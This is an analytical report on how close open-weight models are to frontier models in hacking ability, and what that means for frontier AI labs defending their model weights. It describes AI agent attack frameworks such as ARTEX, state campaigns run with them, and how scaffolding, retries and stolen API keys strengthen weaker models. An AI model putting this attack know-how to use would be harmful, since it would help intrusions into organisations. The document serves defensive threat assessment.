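In June 2026, several people and organisations predicted how soon other companies, or the public, would have models as good at hacking as the newest American ones. The most official forecast came from the Five Eyes intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They described the timeline as "not years, it is months", according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, and cited no secret sources.

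| Forecast from June 2026 | What it predicted | What had happened by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies | Hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would become broadly available within the year | Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. In November, a DeepSeek model came fairly close to a Daybreak model in the Vals test |
| Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee | China was months, "if not now weeks", from comparable frontier AI | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but Epoch AI still put open models six to seven months behind on cyber work |
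| Anthropic | Many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months | OpenAI was already close, and Z.ai got there on one benchmark. The forecast runs until June 2027 |

The Five Eyes forecast has held up well so far, and Anthropic's may turn out too slow. Some people also declared the gap closed too early. In late June, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, but its headline left out the "some". Weeks later, American government testers found GLM-5.2 far behind Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and exploit building.

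"Mythos-level" can mean several things, which makes the forecasts hard to score. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos "within months", although Anthropic's researchers had already said in September that attackers had one. 80,000 Hours compared models on dozens of tests of general ability, while Anthropic looked at cyber work. The cyber comparison matters more to a lab's security team.

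## Can skilled state operators make up for a weaker model?

State hackers with a weaker model can build better scaffolding around it, pay for more attempts, and have skilled people do the parts it can't. In autumn 2026, groups linked to China did all of this with ARTEX, an attack program run mostly on DeepSeek, and targeted hundreds of organisations within weeks. Whether the same methods would get them into a frontier lab depends on what the weaker model lacks.

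### What scaffolding adds

ARTEX is scaffolding, which security researchers often call a harness. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* lists ARTEX's main parts as a command line for the model to use, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that breaks an intrusion into tasks for several agents (copies of a model that each work on their own task). ARTEX contains no model, but its documentation suggests it can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, so its users can switch to a stronger model as soon as they get one.

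A model that does a long job alone has to keep rereading what has happened so far, and it can lose track of its goal among thousands of lines of output. With a planner, one agent keeps track of the goal and gives each worker a short task. This suits open-weight models, which do better on short tasks than on long ones. The shared record keeps workers from repeating each other's failed attempts.

Retries can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. The Last Ones, the simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses, has 32 steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time. It then completes the attack in about 19 percent of runs (0.95^32). If the scaffolding detects each failure and lets the model try that step once more, the success rate per step rises to 99.75 percent and the model completes the attack in about 92 percent of runs. Real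 attacks would gain less, because attackers can't always undo a failed step and models often make the same mistake twice. Retries also don't help if there is a step the model can't do at all.

The institute's results allow a rough guess at how many months of lag better scaffolding could remove. GLM-5.2's lag was nearly three months longer on The Last Ones than on short tasks. If poor organisation explains the whole difference, and better scaffolding fixes it, attackers would close that gap entirely.

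Vincenzo Iozzo, a security researcher, found that a good harness, the software around a model, closes most of the gap between weaker and stronger models. But a lab's security team can use the same harness with its own stronger model, so the harness only narrows the gap if it helps weak models more than strong ones. It probably does on easier jobs, since a model that already finds almost everything has little left to gain. On harder jobs, the stronger model may gain just as much.

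### Seven models in one attack system

In November, the Israeli company A Security tested seven models inside its own four-agent attack system, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The company generated new web applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them, then planted 14 flaws in each and added defences such as filters and request limits. Each model made three runs through the same 100 leads, or possible flaws to check.

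DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run, as did Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models. There were 14 flaws, so DeepSeek probably found 13 per run and the other two 12 each.

Repeating a run helps when a model misses flaws by chance, but not when it consistently overlooks them. GLM-5.3 missed different flaws in different runs and found every flaw at least once over the three. DeepSeek's model found more per run but never found them all, which suggests that it missed the same flaw each time.

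DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85, about 39 times as much. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than Gemini at $9.54. These figures exclude the cost of finding the leads, so a full scan would cost more.

This test is weak evidence about attacks on a lab. The models had leads to follow, while real attackers would have to find their own. A Security was testing its own system on flaws it had planted. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and didn't include the strongest ones, such as Mythos 5.2. The best models also scored so close to full marks that a stronger one could have scored only slightly higher. Since A Security ran no model outside its system, the test can't show how much the scaffolding contributed. It does suggest that a state group with decent software loses little by using a cheap open model against ordinary web applications.

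### How far repetition goes

If a run succeeds with probability p, and every run is independent of the others, the number of runs an attacker needs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success is:

runs = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

On The Last Ones, the open model Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, and the less reliable of the two best closed models finished six in ten. The table converts those rates, and two much lower ones, into the number of runs needed. It assumes each run costs $46, which is what the UK institute paid for one GLM-5.2 run on that network.

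| Chance of success per run | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance | Cost at $46 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 4 | $184 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $1,334 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $13,754 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $137,770 |

The estimate of 29 runs is rough because it rests on a single success. The confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate corresponds to anywhere from six runs to more than 299.

Even the last row would cost less than 2 percent of the $10 million that RAND assigns to an OC4 operation, the level of leading state-sponsored groups, so money isn't the obstacle. Attackers already use far more tokens than testers do. The Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning in a single intrusion, 14 times the limit for one run on The Last Ones, though much of that may have come from agents rereading the same notes. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the group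 may also have cut its costs by running models itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

Others steal the computing power. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, and that stolen keys paid for more searches. Amazon attributed the ARTEX activity it recorded to several China-linked groups, with moderate confidence. A key stolen from a frontier lab's customer can also give an attacker a better model.

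The formula assumes that each run is independent. Suppose a model succeeds in one attack in ten because one network in ten has a weakness it can use, and it always finds that weakness. An attacker who made 29 runs against one network would still have only a 10 percent chance of getting in, while the same runs spread over 29 networks would have a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one. Repetition therefore helps an attacker who will take any victim much more than one who needs a specific lab.

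Detection also limits how much repetition helps. Suppose one failed run in five alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If each run succeeds with probability p, an attacker with unlimited runs gets in with probability p ÷ (p + 0.2 × (1 − p)). That is about 88 percent for a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten, and about 36 percent for one that succeeds in one out of ten. More money doesn't raise either figure. The one-in-five rate is invented, but any rate above zero limits the weaker model more than the stronger one.

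Repeated attempts help little when each has almost no chance of success. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, and no reasonable number of extra attempts would have changed that. Repetition might work for GLM-5.3, a newer open model, which built a complete exploit in 12 percent of its attempts on the same benchmark, according to Anthropic. At that rate, 24 independent attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one complete exploit. If the successes came from only a few of the flaws, though, extra attempts on the others would still fail.

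Attackers have also tried plain repetition on real targets. In October, a Chinese group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. None succeeded, and automatic lockouts stopped almost 98 percent of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

### What people still do

In the cases that investigators have described in detail, a person chose the targets and set the goals. Vapor Panda's operators also stepped in at decision points. CrowdStrike's *Bot Mutiny* (2026) reports that the company recovered transcripts containing instructions in Chinese that were labelled "human instruction". In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents authentication keys from a stolen four-year-old file, which no model could have worked out by reasoning.

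Attackers can break in by hand and leave most of the later work to a model that couldn't have broken in itself. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, investigated an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by Chinese-speaking hackers it couldn't link to a known group. According to Help Net Security, the hackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day, and did nothing for two weeks. Then they installed a program that took orders from a language model on their own server. From that point, it took three to four days to get control of the administrator accounts.

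Expertise also matters when a model is wrong. The operators in the 2025 Claude Code campaign had to check Claude's findings because some were false. An experienced hacker notices such mistakes sooner and knows which suggestions are worth trying. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) describes the operators behind the DeepSeek attacks that TeamT5 studied as experienced.

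The most careful groups may not let a model run an attack. Lawfare describes an espionage group called SilkParasite that uses AI to develop, test and debug its own tools, and changes its servers and files between operations so that investigators can't easily connect them. It contrasts this with the earlier practice of letting Claude do the hacking, which was "error-prone and noisy". Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) also found groups aligned with China using AI to improve exploits and write malware. The model doesn't have to act inside the victim's network for this work, and the hackers can test and correct what it writes before they use it. Using a model several months behind the frontier slows such a group somewhat, but the model's mistakes don't alert the victim.

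### A supply of zero-days

A state group can also make up for a weaker model by getting software flaws from other sources. Skilled groups found and bought zero-days long before language models could help. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's findings that attackers of all kinds exploited 42 percent more zero-days in 2025 than in 2024, and that Chinese groups can use a newly published flaw within 24 hours. CrowdStrike says these patterns began before attackers and researchers used frontier models to find flaws. CrowdStrike (2026) starts counting the 24 hours a little later than the article suggests, from the release of a proof of concept, which is a public demonstration that the flaw can be used.

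China's government may have another way to learn of security flaws. The *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, require companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Some officials therefore learn of flaws while users are still exposed. The rules also forbid researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, or from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

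In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry passes reports of flaws to other bodies, including some that work with the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022, based on timing, that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days. No public case links a flaw reported under these rules to an attack on an AI lab, and a reported flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once the maker publishes a fix.

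Even so, hackers who are supplied with a flaw only need a model's help to turn it into an exploit, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on that task. In that case, a lab's lead in finding flaws matters only if its model finds the same flaw first.

One incident suggests that agents might be starting to find zero-days themselves. In September, an attacker using ARTEX broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns organisations about security flaws. According to BleepingComputer's account, relayed by Bot Mutiny, the attack used two zero-days and went from first access to full control in 12 minutes. It involved more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. The institute attributed it to an AI agent acting autonomously. If the agent discovered both flaws during the attack, repeated attempts with good scaffolding can do more than the benchmarks suggest. But someone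 could have found them beforehand and loaded them into the tool, which would better fit the 12-minute timeline.

### The ARTEX campaigns

A Chinese developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX as a free penetration-testing tool. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used it since at least August against finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Most of the attackers' installations the FBI examined used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family.

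The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. Attacks on South Korean financial companies from late September to early October fit that description. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional work. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one financially motivated person in China, with no confirmed link to the state. The FBI says the attacks exposed personal information on about 67,000 people.

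The first of the two state campaigns began in September. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The group often got privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). One victim was ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' computers. The hackers used stolen credentials for ConnectWise's backup applications to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft cloud accounts.

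Those were attempts, though news reports have sometimes treated them as break-ins. Huntress, a security company that watched some of the activity, counted more than 300 accounts with successful sign-ins by 17 October, according to Tom's Hardware. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) reports Microsoft as saying that most of the group's targeting failed, but that it established lasting privileged access at many organisations in a short time. Part of this also needed no AI. Huntress noticed that the attacker went through the accounts in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked like an ordinary script with a list of targets.

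Vapor Panda started using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, CrowdStrike saw one ARTEX controller attack organisations in at least 14 countries, and it puts the total number of targets in the campaign at more than 200. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists foreign ministries on several continents, telecom companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and 19 American organisations in sectors including semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

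CrowdStrike has given two very different counts of successful attacks. Its written report confirms activity inside nine organisations, where the hackers installed backdoors, and describes extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports about 140, based on CrowdStrike's moderate-confidence statement that about 70 percent of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion. Nine is the safer number for serious break-ins, but the number of organisations the hackers entered is probably between nine and 140.

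| Attacker | When | Models | Reach | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, against the Dutch institute | September 2026 | Not public | One organisation | Full control in 12 minutes |
| Probably one person in China, for money | Late September to early October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plus others | South Korean financial companies | Data on about 67,000 people |
| Storm-0940 | From September | Not public | Hundreds of organisations, plus sign-in attempts at 2,250 ConnectWise customers | More than 300 customer accounts with successful sign-ins |
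| Vapor Panda | From 17 October | Mostly DeepSeek | More than 200 organisations | Activity inside 9, possibly access to about 140 |

Almost all of these findings come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. CrowdStrike is the only source for Vapor Panda. The ConnectWise case is better supported because Microsoft, Huntress and ConnectWise itself each reported on it.

### Breadth and depth

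In September 2025, the hackers who used Claude Code went after about 30 targets and succeeded against a handful. Vapor Panda went after more than 200 in 11 days. Meyers told CyberScoop that intruders working by hand typically ran up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX they could run more than 1,500. CrowdStrike says the tool lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand.

The later group probably had a model at least as good as the earlier group's, along with better software, so the comparison doesn't prove that scaffolding made up for a weaker model. By autumn 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks, and Opus 4.5 is newer than any Claude model the 2025 hackers could have used.

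The campaigns also hit easy targets. Meyers said only the attacks' speed and scale were new, and that organisations which monitor their networks around the clock can still detect them. Vapor Panda's operators told the agents to look for Windows computers that weren't running CrowdStrike's security software. That works in a foreign ministry with gaps in its protection, but the agents would have fewer places to go in a lab that monitors every machine. The published target lists include technology and software companies but no AI lab.

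In a lab that looks for unusual activity, speed can even make AI agents easier to notice than a patient person, because nobody types 1,500 commands an hour. Vapor Panda could slow its agents down, but it would then lose much of the advantage that let it attack 200 organisations at once. Pointing all those agents at one lab wouldn't multiply its chances of success by 200 either, since the attempts would face the same defences and every failure could expose the operation.

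Google's researchers see no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, iTnews reports. It quotes one of them, Rohit Nambiar, calling the activity a warning shot from "skids", meaning unskilled hackers. Meyers, however, said Vapor Panda was already sophisticated before it used AI. Both may be right, because many different groups use ARTEX. A skilled group has more to gain from it than an unskilled one, since its best people can leave routine break-ins to the agents and work on the targets that need their skill.

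For a frontier lab, the ConnectWise break-in is the more worrying case. The group's 151,000 password guesses failed, but one supplier's credentials got it into more than 300 customer accounts within days. Labs also depend on outside software and cloud services. A state group could use cheap agents to try to break into hundreds of a lab's suppliers, needing only one success, and then hand that access to its best human hackers for the final, stealthy part of the operation.

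## If defenders search with the stronger model first, what is left for attackers to find?

A lab that searches its code with a stronger model, and repairs what it finds, should leave little for a weaker model to find later. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, state attackers get each new level of ability after the lab has used it, so they always search code that the lab has already searched. This only works if the stronger model finds everything the weaker one would have found. Tests from 2026 show that it often doesn't, although a lab can find much of what it missed by searching with several models.

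### The case for searching first

Each version of a program has a finite number of flaws, and once the lab repairs one, no attacker can use it, whatever model they have. A lab can also give its model the full source code of its internal systems, while an outsider has to steal that code or probe the running system. Labs get a better model every few months and can use it to search again for flaws that the previous model missed.

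Suppose a lab searches its code for flaws in April with its newest model and again in August with the next one. If an attacker gets a model as strong as the April one in September, they can use only flaws that both searches missed, flaws the lab hasn't fixed yet, and flaws in code written since August. Attackers can also read open-source software, so there the lab's only advantage is its head start.

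### Do different models find the same flaws?

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, have often seen different people find the same bugs with AI. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers usually find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026).

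If spies found the same bugs as everyone else, a lab that searched first would remove most of what they could use. Linux developers can't tell whether spies do, because they see only the bugs that people report, and a spy who finds an unusual one keeps quiet about it. A state group could also use different tools from the researchers Torvalds was complaining about.

An older test, *QuiLL* (2025), is consistent with the Linux reports. It compared models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 on published flaws. Nearly all the models detected and correctly explained certain flaws, and none could explain certain others. This overlap would help a lab whose attackers rely on AI alone, though a skilled person might still find the flaws that every model misses. Some of these flaws may also have been described in the models' training data.

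The most useful measurement avoids that problem by using unpublished flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) used 24 combinations of model and software to search about 150 files of a real program that passes requests to language models. They ran each combination twice and confirmed 265 separate security flaws in total. The best combination found 60.4 percent of them in its two runs and missed about 105 that other combinations found.

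About 38 of the 265 flaws in the study (14.3 percent) turned up in only one model's search. Some cheap models found flaws that more expensive ones missed, so the stronger model didn't find everything the weaker ones did. The study covers one program, and its count leaves out any flaws that every model missed.

Combining models can help attackers too. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the ten break-in scenarios he had used to compare GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek did worse than GLM-5.1 overall but approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of their two results for each scenario, the pair matched the closed model Opus 4.7. The pair had twice as many tokens, but a full DeepSeek run cost $3.57, compared with $129.24 for an Opus run. These scenarios test breaking into a running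 system, so they don't show how much the models' findings would overlap when searching source code.

Anthropic's test on published flaws leaves the same question open, because the totals for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 don't show whether Opus found any of the flaws that Mythos missed.

Ordinary security tools may also find flaws that models miss. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with the security company Snyk's own scanner, which checks code against rules without running it. On one test project, the models found a database password written into the code and three other kinds of flaw in all 25 runs. They were weaker on systematic problems such as missing resource limits. The list of flaws came from Snyk's scanner, so the scanner automatically scored 100 percent and the test can't show how much it missed.

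### Searching twice with the same model

Even the same model doesn't find the same flaws every time. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, an average run found 68 to 91 percent of the flaws found in two runs combined, depending on the model. The overlap between runs gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the model could find but hasn't yet, just as biologists estimate a fish population by counting how many marked fish they catch again.

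Suppose the least consistent model found 68 flaws in each of two runs, and 100 different flaws in total. The second run then found 36 of the first run's 68 flaws, or 53 percent, which suggests that one run finds about 53 percent of the flaws the model can find. The total would be 68 ÷ 0.53, or about 128, which leaves about 28 flaws unfound after two runs. For the most consistent model, the same calculation leaves about one. The real remainders are probably larger, because the calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find.

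An attacker with the same model, or an equally strong one, might find some of those 28 flaws just by running it again. A lab can reduce this risk by repeating its search until new runs find nothing.

A lab can also download GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's models and run them on its own code, rather than rely on its stronger model to find everything they would. At DeepSeek's prices, the extra search costs little. This is probably the best answer to the problem of different models finding different flaws, but it doesn't cover flaws found by a state's unpublished models or by an attacker who combines a public model with unusual tools or human skill.

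### How often two people found the same zero-day before AI

Older research found much less overlap than the Linux developers now see. In 2017, RAND studied a private group's collection of zero-day exploits, which stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance of somebody else independently finding a given flaw at less than 1 percent in 90 days and 5.7 percent in a year. About 40 percent of the flaws became public over the life of the collection.

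Over a head start of four to seven months, ordinary searching by everyone else would have exposed only a few percent of that collection. Such a low rate is bad for defenders, because fixing the flaws they find removes little from an intelligence agency's stock if the agency has found different ones.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two parties had separately reported each of 340 flaws, or 12.7 percent of the total. The share ranged from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, whose records were incomplete, to 21.9 percent for Android. These are shares of all recorded flaws, so they aren't comparable with RAND's yearly rate. They probably also understate the overlap, because once a flaw is fixed, nobody can rediscover it in the current version.

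Both studies cover people using older tools, and neither measured what happens when a defender deliberately searches a whole system. A lab that runs several strong models over its code many times should find far more of the flaws an attacker holds than those rates suggest. But a state group may have found its best flaws through months of expert work, and nobody has measured how many of those a model would find.

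### Do flaws run out?

Evidence on whether software runs out of flaws to find is mixed. In his dissertation, Ozment found that people were discovering flaws at a falling rate in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews. In *SoK*, a review led by the US standards institute NIST, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite that kind of decline alongside another study that found no clear depletion in mature software, and they treat the question as open.

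By their own figures for 2026, the number of published flaws more than doubled in a year, and researchers reported several times as many severe flaws that had been in widely used code for at least a decade. People and older tools had already searched much of that code. So even when one kind of searcher seems to be running out of flaws to find, a better one can still find many.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. Even if this is true, a lab needs to remove only the flaws that its attackers could find and use in the next few months.

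Defenders have to keep searching because new code brings new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's flaws as a pool that refills as the company changes its software. A lab can slow the refilling by searching every change before deploying it, but a single search before a model's release covers only the code that existed at the time.

### Five flaws left out of 100

A simple calculation shows how much the remaining flaws matter. Suppose a lab's systems contain 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the lab finds and repairs 95. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the chances are independent, then:

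chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 41 percent

Without the lab's search, the attacker would almost certainly have found a flaw. Repairing 95 percent of the flaws has more than halved the lab's risk but hasn't cut it by 95 percent.

| Change to the example | Flaws left | Attacker's chance of finding each | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% | 41% |
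| Lab repairs 99 flaws | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Lab repairs only 80 flaws | 20 | 10% | 88% |
| Systems start with 1,000 flaws and the lab repairs 95 percent | 50 | 10% | Over 99% |
| Attacker adds a second, equally good model that finds different flaws | 5 | 19% | 65% |
| The remaining flaws are much harder to find | 5 | 1% | 5% |

When the risk is small, halving either the number of flaws left or the attacker's chance of finding each one roughly halves the risk. The percentage repaired is a poor measure on its own, because repairing 95 percent of 1,000 flaws leaves ten times as many as repairing 95 percent of 100.

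The attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on how much the two searches overlap. Suppose the attacker has a 46 percent chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 1 percent chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. The average is still 10 percent. If the lab finds all the easy flaws and 75 of the hard ones, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the last five is only about 5 percent. If the flaws the two models find are unrelated, that chance stays at 41 percent.

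In *Tipping the Scales*, the think tank analyst Withers (2025) argues that it is currently impractical to find and repair every flaw in modern software, so defenders have to hope that the ones they miss are too difficult for attackers.

A lab can't check how close it is to 95 percent, because nobody knows how many flaws AI systems miss in real software. For that reason, Lbath and colleagues rated the systems by the share of their reports that were correct. Lbath and colleagues also cite a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw. At that rate, about seven of the 95 repairs in the example would fail, leaving the attacker 12 flaws to look for and a 72 percent chance of finding at least one.

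New code has a similar effect. Suppose the lab adds ten usable flaws a month and its search catches 95 percent of them. After six months it has missed three more, which raises the total to eight and the attacker's chance of finding at least one to 57 percent. If the lab had searched none of the new code, there would be 65 flaws and the attacker would almost certainly find one.

### When an attacker needs several flaws

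An attacker may need a chain of flaws, such as one to get into the network, one to take control of a machine, and one to reach the model weights. If five flaws of each kind remain, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one of a given kind is 41 percent, and the chance of completing the chain is about 7 percent. If 50 of each kind remain, the chance of completing the chain is about 98 percent. The need for a chain therefore protects a lab only after the lab has searched thoroughly for flaws.

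A lab can also concentrate on one link in the chain. If it reduces the flaws that lead to the weights from five to one, the attacker's chance falls from 7 percent to under 2 percent, even if the other two links don't change. That is more practical than trying to find every flaw.

Herr and colleagues wrote that an intelligence organisation probably has the skill to combine flaws that are of little use on their own into a working exploit. A lab that repairs only the flaws its model rates as severe could therefore leave all the parts of such an exploit in place.

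### Searching everything or one target

Defenders have to search every part of their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Older security software cost little to run, so defenders could afford to use it everywhere. Withers argues that they could be unable to do the same with the strongest AI models, because these cost more to run and often do better the longer they work.

Suppose a lab's software has 1,000 parts and searching each one costs $10,000, so the lab pays $10 million to search them all. An attacker who spends $100,000 on a single part searches it ten times as intensively for 1 percent of the lab's total cost. But the attacker doesn't know which part contains a flaw and may spend the money on one that has none.

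This is less of a problem for a lab than for most companies. A $10 million search costs far less than training a frontier model, and a lab runs its own models at cost. It can also spend more on the parts that connect the outside world to the weights. A hospital with thousands of machines and a small security budget can't do the same.

The balance may also change as prices fall. Withers says the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, so searching with last year's level of ability is cheap for everyone. But the newest models, which a lab would use to stay ahead, still cost a lot to run. Withers also says he wrote more about AI favouring attackers because the consequences would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

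In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term and recommend giving defenders early access as one way to change that.

### Thefts that need no software flaw

Searching code for flaws won't stop thefts that rely on other methods. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) collects figures from two large sets of investigations. Verizon, the American telecom company, found that attackers exploited flaws in 20 percent of breaches, stolen credentials in 22 percent, and phishing in 16 percent. The security company Mandiant found that exploits were the most common way in, at 33 percent of its cases.

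So even a lab with no software flaws would have blocked only about a fifth to a third of the break-ins in those figures, and some of those attackers would have switched to another method. Many of the exploited flaws were already known and had fixes the victims could have installed. State attacks on AI labs may look different, since a state can afford more zero-days than most attackers, but it can also afford to bribe employees or break into a lab's suppliers.

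Searching code still helps a little against stolen passwords. A model can find passwords that programmers left in the code, as the models in Snyk's test did every time. It can also find the flaws an intruder would need after logging in.

In the three-link example, an attacker with an employee's password can skip the first link, which raises the chance of reaching the weights from 7 percent to 17 percent. If the password also gives control of the right machine, the chance rises to 41 percent. An employee who already has permission to copy the weights doesn't need to find any flaws.

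## How quickly do the flaws that a strong model finds get fixed?

By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Companies seem to fix their own code much faster. A lab runs both kinds of software, so the value of its head start depends on how much of it the lab can fix without waiting for someone else.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

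A model's search produces suspected flaws, called candidates. Somebody has to reproduce each one, decide whether it is real and judge how serious it is. If the software belongs to someone else, the finder then reports the flaw privately. The maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project, write a fix, test it and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the new version. SRLabs, a German security consultancy, argues that the number of flaws found isn't a result in itself, because users are no safer until they have the fix.

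Anthropic's May 2026 update gives figures for most of these stages. Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the possible flaws it found as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. If the second rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be real and serious.

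Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, which makes the fixes hard to count. Many maintainers were already overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

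### What had changed by November

The latest published totals cover flaws of every severity, so the right comparison is with May's totals for every severity, not with the 75 out of 530. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
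|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of those reported) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent out roughly 21 reports a day, while maintainers patched about three flaws a day. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged also fell.

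How recently the flaws were reported no longer explains the backlog. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. Some probably never needed a patch, because Anthropic has since withdrawn some findings and removed others as duplicates.

Checking is also slow. Reviewers checked about 27 candidates a day between May and November, and at that rate the remaining 31,590 would take more than three years. Anthropic therefore sends many findings to maintainers without an outside check, and these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports.

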